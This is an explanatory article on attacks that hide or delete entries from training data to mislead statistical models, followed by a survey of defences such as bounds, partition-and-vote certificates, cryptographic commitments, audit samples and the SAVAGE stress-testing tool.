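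A semi-random adversary is an attacker who can only add helpful-looking information to random data. In 2018, Cheng and Ge studied one for matrix completion, the task of filling in a large table, such as users' film ratings, from its visible entries. Several fast algorithms provably work if every entry is visible with the same probability p. Cheng and Ge let the attacker reveal additional true entries, so that each entry was visible with probability *at least* p, and constructed cases in which those algorithms got stuck on a wrong answer. To remedy this, they first reweighted the visible entries so that the table again resembled a uniformly random sample.

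### Deep networks

These formulas don't give a safe number of missing records for a deep network. The proofs assume normally distributed data, and most deal with a linear relationship or a single mean. Images and text aren't normally distributed, so the tail methods' guarantees don't apply to them.

The measure of error is also different. Diakonikolas and colleagues measure the distance between estimated and true coefficients. For a deep network, the accuracy of the predictions matters instead, because many different parameter settings can compute the same function. Diakonikolas and colleagues do extend some of their lower bounds to the prediction error of models that apply one simple non-linear function to a weighted sum, as a single artificial neuron does, but a deep network has many layers of such neurons.

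The threshold of 1/√d is especially unlikely to carry over directly. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000 columns, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model can often infer a missing one from those around it. In this respect, an image is more like the table whose third column is the sum of the first two than like a regression with independent predictors. Knowing where the gaps are could then help, but experiments are needed to measure how much it would help against an attacker who chooses the gaps.

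## What protects against an adversary who withholds data?

When Koyuncu and colleagues published their masking attack at the AAAI conference in March 2026, they wrote that no defence against it existed. A better way of filling gaps is unlikely to be enough. Azad and Kukar (2025) note that even advanced imputation methods are rarely robust when gaps depend on the hidden values, and that most tests of combined methods use MCAR or MAR gaps. The lower bounds of Diakonikolas and colleagues apply to every estimator if the attacker can choose which entries to hide. A modeller therefore needs information from outside the table or must accept a less precise answer.

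### Training against the worst way to fill the gaps

*Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023) presents the closest thing to a purpose-built defence, a method called Better Fair than Sorry. It is designed for models that should treat two groups alike when some group labels are missing. A revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Suppose a bank wants to approve loans for men and women at similar rates, but knows the gender of only some customers. An attacker who chooses which genders to hide can make a biased data set look fair once the bank fills in the missing values, leaving fairness training little to correct. In a small example from the paper, approval rates differ by 25 percentage points among customers whose gender is visible. If the bank assigns each remaining customer the most common gender among their contacts, the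 difference shrinks to 9 points. Under the worst possible assignment of the missing genders, it is 47 points.

The method trains three neural networks together. The first makes the loan decisions. The second predicts each customer's gender from the first network's internal features, and training penalises the first network when those predictions are right. The third fills in the missing genders. Its output has to match the genders that are visible, but it is trained to fill in the missing ones with values that make gender easier to predict. The decision network therefore has to be fair even if the true missing values are unfavourable.

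Lina and Silva report that this often balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods did. On data about bail decisions, the difference between the groups was 8.0 points, compared with 11.7 for the only rival that could run without any group labels. Every label was missing in that test, so an attacker could not have chosen which ones to hide. In the tests where the attacker did choose, it hid the labels of people with the fewest links to others, which are the hardest to impute. This is a simple rule, and a real attacker could search for a better one. Lina and Silva proved that finding the most misleading set of gaps is NP-hard even in a simplified version of the problem, but an attacker only needs a set that is misleading enough.

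The method protects one column for one purpose, and it wouldn't help an analyst who wants to know the effect of a drug.

### Discarding suspicious records

Data valuation is a common defence against poisoning. The modeller scores each training record by how much it improves predictions on a small, clean dataset, then discards the records with the lowest scores. In their 2024 preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues tested two such methods against the attack they had designed for complete-case analysis. They filled the gaps with column means before scoring because they knew of no valuation method for incomplete records.

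The test on the house-price data used KNN-Shapley, which measures how much a record improves a nearest-neighbour model, averaged over the groups of other records it could join. The effect of income became significant again after the modeller discarded 30% of the records. The test on the wine data used LAVA, which scores records by how much they add to the distance between the training data and the clean data. Even after the modeller discarded half the records, the average p-value for alcohol was still about 0.1, so the attack still worked. Each method was tested on only one data set, so the results don't show which is better.

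The success on house prices was also partial. An analyst would have concluded that income matters, but the fitted coefficients were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true coefficients.

The six-record example from the section on masking shows why discarding records is a poor remedy. A perfect filter would discard the two records in which the attacker hid x, but the slope in the remaining four would still be 0 instead of 1/3. To recover a positive slope, the filter would have to discard true, complete records that contradict the clean set. The answer would then come largely from the clean set, which the modeller might as well have analysed directly.

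### Modelling how the gaps arose

Instead of assuming that the gaps are harmless, a modeller can fit a model of the data and a model of the gaps together. If x is the complete record and r marks which of its entries are visible, the joint model is

p(x, r) = p(x) × p(r | x)

If incomes in similar surveys follow a known curve, and a new survey has fewer high incomes than that curve predicts, a model can infer that high earners left more blanks. Not-MIWAE, which Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen introduced, makes this kind of inference with neural networks. But the visible data aren't enough to determine which mechanism produced the gaps, so every method of this kind has to add an assumption.

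Koyuncu and colleagues expect these methods to resist their attack to some extent, though they didn't test them. They also point out that not-MIWAE and one of its successors assume that, given the complete record, gaps in different columns occur independently. An attacker who masks two columns can violate this assumption by never hiding both values in the same record.

Another successor assumes that hidden values are unrelated to visible ones among records with the same pattern of gaps. The six-record attack breaks this assumption, because the hidden x equals the visible y in both masked records. A modeller who makes the assumption anyway will get a slope of 0, as the attacker intended.

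Assuming that the chance of a gap depends only on the hidden value, x, also fails. The four complete records contain one of each combination of x and y, so for each value of x, half the y values are 1 and half are −1. If gaps depended only on x, the full table would have the same balance and the slope would again be 0. If the modeller allows gaps to depend on both x and y, every slope from −1/3 to 1/3 fits the data equally well.

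Methods that correct for random gaps don't help either. Wu and colleagues divide the products of visible predictors and outcomes by the probability that an entry is visible. In the example these products add up to zero, so the result is still zero after the division.

*MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) addresses a related problem in which the pattern of missing data changes between training and use, for example because a new clinic doesn't record certain tests. During training, the method hides more entries at random and pushes the model to give the same answer with and without them. This should make predictions depend less on any single column. However, the model still learns from the visible training entries, so it can't learn a relationship that an attacker has removed from them.

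### Reporting a range

A modeller who can't know the hidden values can work out every answer they allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and treatment effects. Suppose 1,000 people receive a yes-or-no question, 900 answer, and 540 of those say yes. The yes rate among the answers is 60%. If all 100 missing answers were no, the rate for the whole group would be 54%, and if they were all yes, it would be 64%. For a missing share m and a visible yes rate p, the limits are

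lowest = (1 − m) × p

highest = (1 − m) × p + m

The true rate lies between these bounds whatever rule the attacker used. The distance between the bounds is m, here 10 points, and a larger survey with the same share of missing data doesn't reduce it.

When comparing two groups, outcomes can be missing from both. Suppose 60% of the visible outcomes are good in a treated group and 50% in an untreated group, with 10% of outcomes missing in each. The share of all outcomes that are good is then between 54% and 64% in the treated group and between 45% and 55% in the untreated group, so the treatment effect could be anything from −1 to +19 points. Far fewer outcomes would have to be missing to determine from such a range whether an effect as small as the 1.6 points in the Twins data is positive or negative.

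These limits work because a yes-or-no answer can only be 0 or 1. If even one income is missing, the average income has no upper limit, but the median still has one. If 10% of incomes are missing, the true median must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the visible ones.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden values differ from the visible ones. If the yes rate among the missing answers is within 20 points of the visible 60%, the overall rate must be between 58% and 62%. An attacker can ignore such a limit, so it is safer to calculate how extreme the hidden values would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In this example, most people said yes even if every missing answer was no, but the claim that at least 56% said yes is false if fewer than 20 of the 100 missing answers were yes.

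Calculating a range is harder for a regression, because the hidden values affect all the coefficients together. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, built a system called ZORRO that trains a linear model on all possible completions at once. It writes each missing value as an expression. An age between 20 and 60, for example, becomes

40 + 20ε

where ε can be anything from −1 to 1. ZORRO runs the training steps on these expressions instead of on numbers. Each coefficient ends up as an expression too, and its smallest and largest values give the range.

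Keeping track of ε gives narrower ranges than storing only the limits. If the software stored only "20 to 60", it would calculate the age minus itself as anything from −40 to 40. If it stores the age as an expression containing ε, the identical terms cancel and the result is 0.

Training also multiplies the expressions together, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of steps. ZORRO therefore replaces complicated terms with simpler ones that cover at least the same values. The range then contains every possible model, but it may be wider than necessary. With some simplifications the range keeps growing at every step, so Zhu and colleagues developed one that makes it converge for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

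As long as the limits on each missing value are correct, the true table is one of the completions, so the guarantee holds against an attacker who masks entries. The attacker can still make the range too wide to be useful. In the six-record example, an analyst who sees a range from −1/3 to 1/3 can avoid falsely claiming that x and y are unrelated, but still can't tell whether the relationship is positive or negative.

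### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate gives a sharper guarantee, but only for a limited number of changes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each training record to assign it to one of k groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and has the classifiers vote. Inserting or deleting a record therefore affects only one group and changes at most one vote.

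Let g be the number of votes by which the winning class leads the next one. A changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to its rival, so after m changes the lead is at least g − 2m. The prediction is safe as long as

m < g/2

With 620 votes against 380, the lead is 240. After 119 changes the vote could be 501 to 499, and the prediction would not change, but one more change could produce a tie.

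This guarantee also covers deletions that happened before the modeller received the data. The original table is the received table with the deleted records inserted, so if the attacker deleted at most 119 records, the original table would have given the same prediction. The deletion audits described earlier can't provide this guarantee.

Masking requires more care. If the hash uses the whole record, blanking one entry can move the record to a different group and affect two votes. The 240-vote lead then protects against only 59 masked records. Assigning records by a fixed identifier avoids this. The modeller also has to fill the gaps separately within each group. If every group uses the column mean from the whole table, one blank entry can change all 1,000 classifiers, and the certificate no longer holds.

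The Twins attack exceeds these limits. It hid about 820 entries, or 7.2% of the entries in two columns of about 5,700 training records. Each record has two such entries, so the attack affected at least 410 records. Even a unanimous vote would need 821 groups to tolerate that many. Each group would then have about seven records, too few records to fit a model with 30 background variables.

The Twins analysis also estimates a number rather than a class. A modeller could take the median of the groups' estimates, since changing m groups can move the median by at most m places in the ranking. But with 57 groups of 100 records, each group's estimate would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and an attacker who changed ten records could move the median by more than 3 points, when the true effect is only 1.6 points.

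The method works better when the data set is large and the task is easy. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but against only nine on the photos of CIFAR-10. Small groups of photos produce weak classifiers, which disagree more often.

### Proving that nothing is missing

The defences so far accept that data are missing and try to limit the damage, but a modeller can also make omissions visible. Signatures alone don't reveal a deleted reading, but if each sensor signs its readings together with a running number, deleting number 57 leaves a gap between 56 and 58. The supplier could still cut off the end of the series, so the sensor should also sign the number of readings it took each day. The modeller also needs a list of sensors, or the supplier could leave out a whole sensor unnoticed.

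For records that don't come from a sensor with a counter, such as patient files and survey forms, the supplier can keep an append-only log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one. Removing an old entry changes all the later hashes. Someone other than the supplier has to store the latest hash, because otherwise the supplier could rebuild the log without the unwanted record.

A supplier can commit to a finished table by publishing a single hash computed from every record. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the table will no longer match it if anyone removes or changes a record. If the supplier hashes each record and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, proving that a particular record is among a million takes only about 20 hashes.

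The commitment has to come before the supplier decides what to hide. If a hospital commits to its table before it learns which question the analyst will ask, it can't quietly drop the patients who matter for that question.

A supplier can also commit to each entry separately, adding a random number to each so that nobody can work out a yes-or-no answer by testing both possibilities against the commitment. If the hospital committed to a weight in January and later says that it never recorded one, the modeller knows that the hospital withheld it. The modeller can also ask the hospital to reveal a random selection of the hidden entries, and the commitments prevent the hospital from substituting other values.

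None of this protects against a supplier who filters data before recording them. Lina and Silva point out that data with certain fields left unlogged still pass every integrity check, and that the omission looks the same as an ordinary technical fault. Counters and commitments therefore work best when they start at the sensor or with the person filling in the form, before a dishonest supplier can interfere.

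*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can convince an outsider that a model came from a stated data set. One check uses copies of the model saved during training. A network temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so these copies give evidence of which data the developer used. The developer also commits to a random seed in advance, which would make the reordering attacks described earlier harder. These checks can reveal that a developer secretly left out part of the declared data, but not that a supplier withheld records before the developer declared the data set.

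Knowing how much data is missing is useful even when the data can't be recovered. Without a count, a modeller can't calculate a range for deleted records or tell whether a certificate that covers 119 changes is large enough.

### Checking against complete data

A small complete sample can replace a wide range with a fairly precise estimate. In the survey above, 100 of 1,000 people didn't answer, so the yes rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. Suppose the modeller contacts 50 of the 100, chosen at random, and finds that 40 would have said yes. This suggests that 80% of all 100 would have said yes, which puts the overall rate at 62%, with a margin of error of about one point. If ten of the 50 can't be reached, the range grows by about 2 points, because those ten represent a fifth of the missing answers.

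The modeller has to choose this sample once the supplier can no longer change which entries are missing, and obtain the answers without going through the supplier. Otherwise the supplier could leave the chosen people's entries intact or influence what they report.

A complete sample can also expose an attack on a regression if the modeller fits the same regression to it. That would have been a better test than checking accuracy on the 20% of the wine data that Koyuncu and colleagues kept complete for an auditor. The effect of alcohol was almost 14 standard errors from zero in the roughly 5,200 training wines, so it should be about 7 standard errors from zero in the 1,300 complete ones. That result would clearly contradict an attacked model in which alcohol has no effect.

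Detecting a weaker effect requires a larger audit sample. The effect of the instalment rate on credit risk was about 3.5 standard errors from zero in 900 training records. In the 100 records reserved for the auditor, it would be about 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is too weak to contradict the result of the attack.

Overlapping sources can serve the same purpose. If two hospitals treated some of the same patients, an entry that one hospital leaves blank may appear in the other's data. Even without shared patients, the modeller can repeat the analysis leaving out each supplier in turn. In the Twins experiment where an attacker controlled a quarter of the records, leaving out that quarter should bring the linear estimate from +2.26 points back to about −1.6, while leaving out an honest quarter should not. But honest suppliers may serve different kinds of people, so a supplier whose data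 change the result isn't necessarily dishonest.

### Searching for the worst pattern of gaps

A modeller can also test a system by attacking it before an adversary does. SAVAGE, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper with the census figures, searches for the realistic patterns of missing data and other errors that do the most damage to a given pipeline (all the steps from cleaning the data to training the model).

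SAVAGE describes each pattern as a rule that a person can read, such as "hide the wage if the person is self-employed and over 50". The upper level of its search decides which columns the rule depends on. It starts with rules based on one column, keeps the most harmful ones, adds another column to each, and repeats. The lower level adjusts details such as the age limit and the probability of a gap, concentrating on settings similar to those that have done the most damage so far. SAVAGE tests each candidate by running the whole pipeline and measuring the result, so it needs no gradients and works with any model.

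Zhu and colleagues measured damage with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results for a pipeline that used BoostClean, an automatic data-cleaning system, on census data in which errors affected 10% of the records.

| Method | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|
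| Random corruption, worst of 100 tries | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Back-gradient poisoning | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-cancelling poisoning | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gaps chosen by SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The two poisoning attacks altered values, while SAVAGE only hid them. False values can in principle do at least as much harm as missing ones, so the difference must come from how the methods selected their targets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the poisoning attacks selected records largely at random, while SAVAGE concentrated on particular groups of people.

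According to the paper's summary, corrupting around 5% of the data severely harms performance, although most of the detailed results use 10% or more. Most cleaning methods lost more than 0.05 AUC when fewer than 10% of the entries in one column were missing. Selection bias, in which whole records disappear, did more harm than gaps for the same budget.

SAVAGE also found weaknesses that hand-designed tests had missed. On a diabetes data set, the F1 score was 0.87 in an earlier benchmark with gaps in 30% of the records, but SAVAGE lowered it to 0.36. At a budget of 10%, its most harmful rule hid values for people with at most two pregnancies, no family history of diabetes and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. None of the hand-written patterns had used the diagnosis, the outcome the model has to predict.

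Methods that estimate uncertainty also failed. Conformal prediction gives an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. With a target of 80%, the intervals contained the true value 80.0% of the time on complete data, but 70.8% of the time after SAVAGE hid about a quarter of the values in one column. For a version designed to handle missing values, that share fell from 81.6% to 73.5%.

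A modeller can use such results to choose a more robust pipeline and to decide which columns most need an audit. Random forests were more robust than single decision trees or neural networks, and filling in missing values from similar records generally worked better than using the mean. For most pipelines, the search took less than 20 minutes on 30,000 records. Zhu and colleagues also searched a 1% sample of a table of 3.2 million mortgage applications and found patterns that were just as harmful in the full table.

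A pipeline may still be vulnerable even if SAVAGE finds no way to do it serious damage. SAVAGE tries only a fraction of the possible rules, and an attacker can use masks too complicated for a rule to describe. Zhu and colleagues also measured only accuracy, fairness and coverage, and did not test whether missing data could reverse the sign of an estimated treatment effect.

### Removing the reason to withhold

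Some people withhold data because they get a better result from the model that way. Suppose a lender replaces missing exam scores with the average, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. Applicants who score below 50 do better by leaving their score out. Once they do, the average reported score rises to 75, and everyone below 75 has a reason to withhold too. If the lender keeps updating the average, almost nobody will report a score.

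Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, designed classifiers in which revealing another true value never makes the decision worse for the applicant. One way to do this is to treat a blank as the lowest possible score and never penalise a higher one. A lender can also convert an existing classifier by accepting an applicant whenever that classifier would accept some subset of the revealed values. Revealing more then only adds to the subsets the lender considers.

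Treating blanks as the lowest score penalizes honest applicants who never took the exam. Accepting applicants if any subset of their data qualifies them avoids some of that, but it also accepts applicants whose full records would have led to a rejection. Both rules are meant for people who withhold their own data to get a better decision, and don't stop a supplier who wants the trained model itself to be wrong.

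A similar rule can work if the data's user knows whether the supplier wants the estimate to be higher or lower. If a regulator announces that it will count every missing emissions reading as the highest plausible value, a factory gains nothing by hiding high readings. But this biases the estimate upwards when readings are missing because a sensor failed.

### Coverage, cost and evidence

| Defence | What it covers | Cost | Evidence |
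|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filling | Masking of a group label in graph models | Lower accuracy on some data | Tests against simple attacks |
| Data valuation | Masking, after imputation | A clean data set and 30% to 50% of the records | Partial success on one data set, failure on another |
| Modelling the gaps | Masking that follows the assumed rule | An assumption the data can't confirm | No test against an attacker who masks entries |
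| Ranges | Masking by any rule, and deletion if the number is known | Answers that may be too wide to use | Mathematical proof |
| Partition and vote | Insertion, deletion or masking in a limited number of records | Less accurate models | Mathematical proof, but the limit is too low for the Twins attack |
| Counters, logs and commitments | Deletion and masking after the data are recorded | Changes to how suppliers record data | Follows from the cryptography, if recording is honest |
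| Audit samples and overlapping sources | Masking and deletion | Access to people or records without the supplier's help | Standard sampling theory, but weak effects need large samples |
| Stress tests with SAVAGE | Masking, deletion and label errors that follow simple rules | Usually under 20 minutes of computing | Finds weaknesses but can't prove safety |
| Incentive rules | People who withhold their own data to get a better decision | Unfair or overly generous decisions in some cases | Proof for the decision rule, but no protection for the training data |
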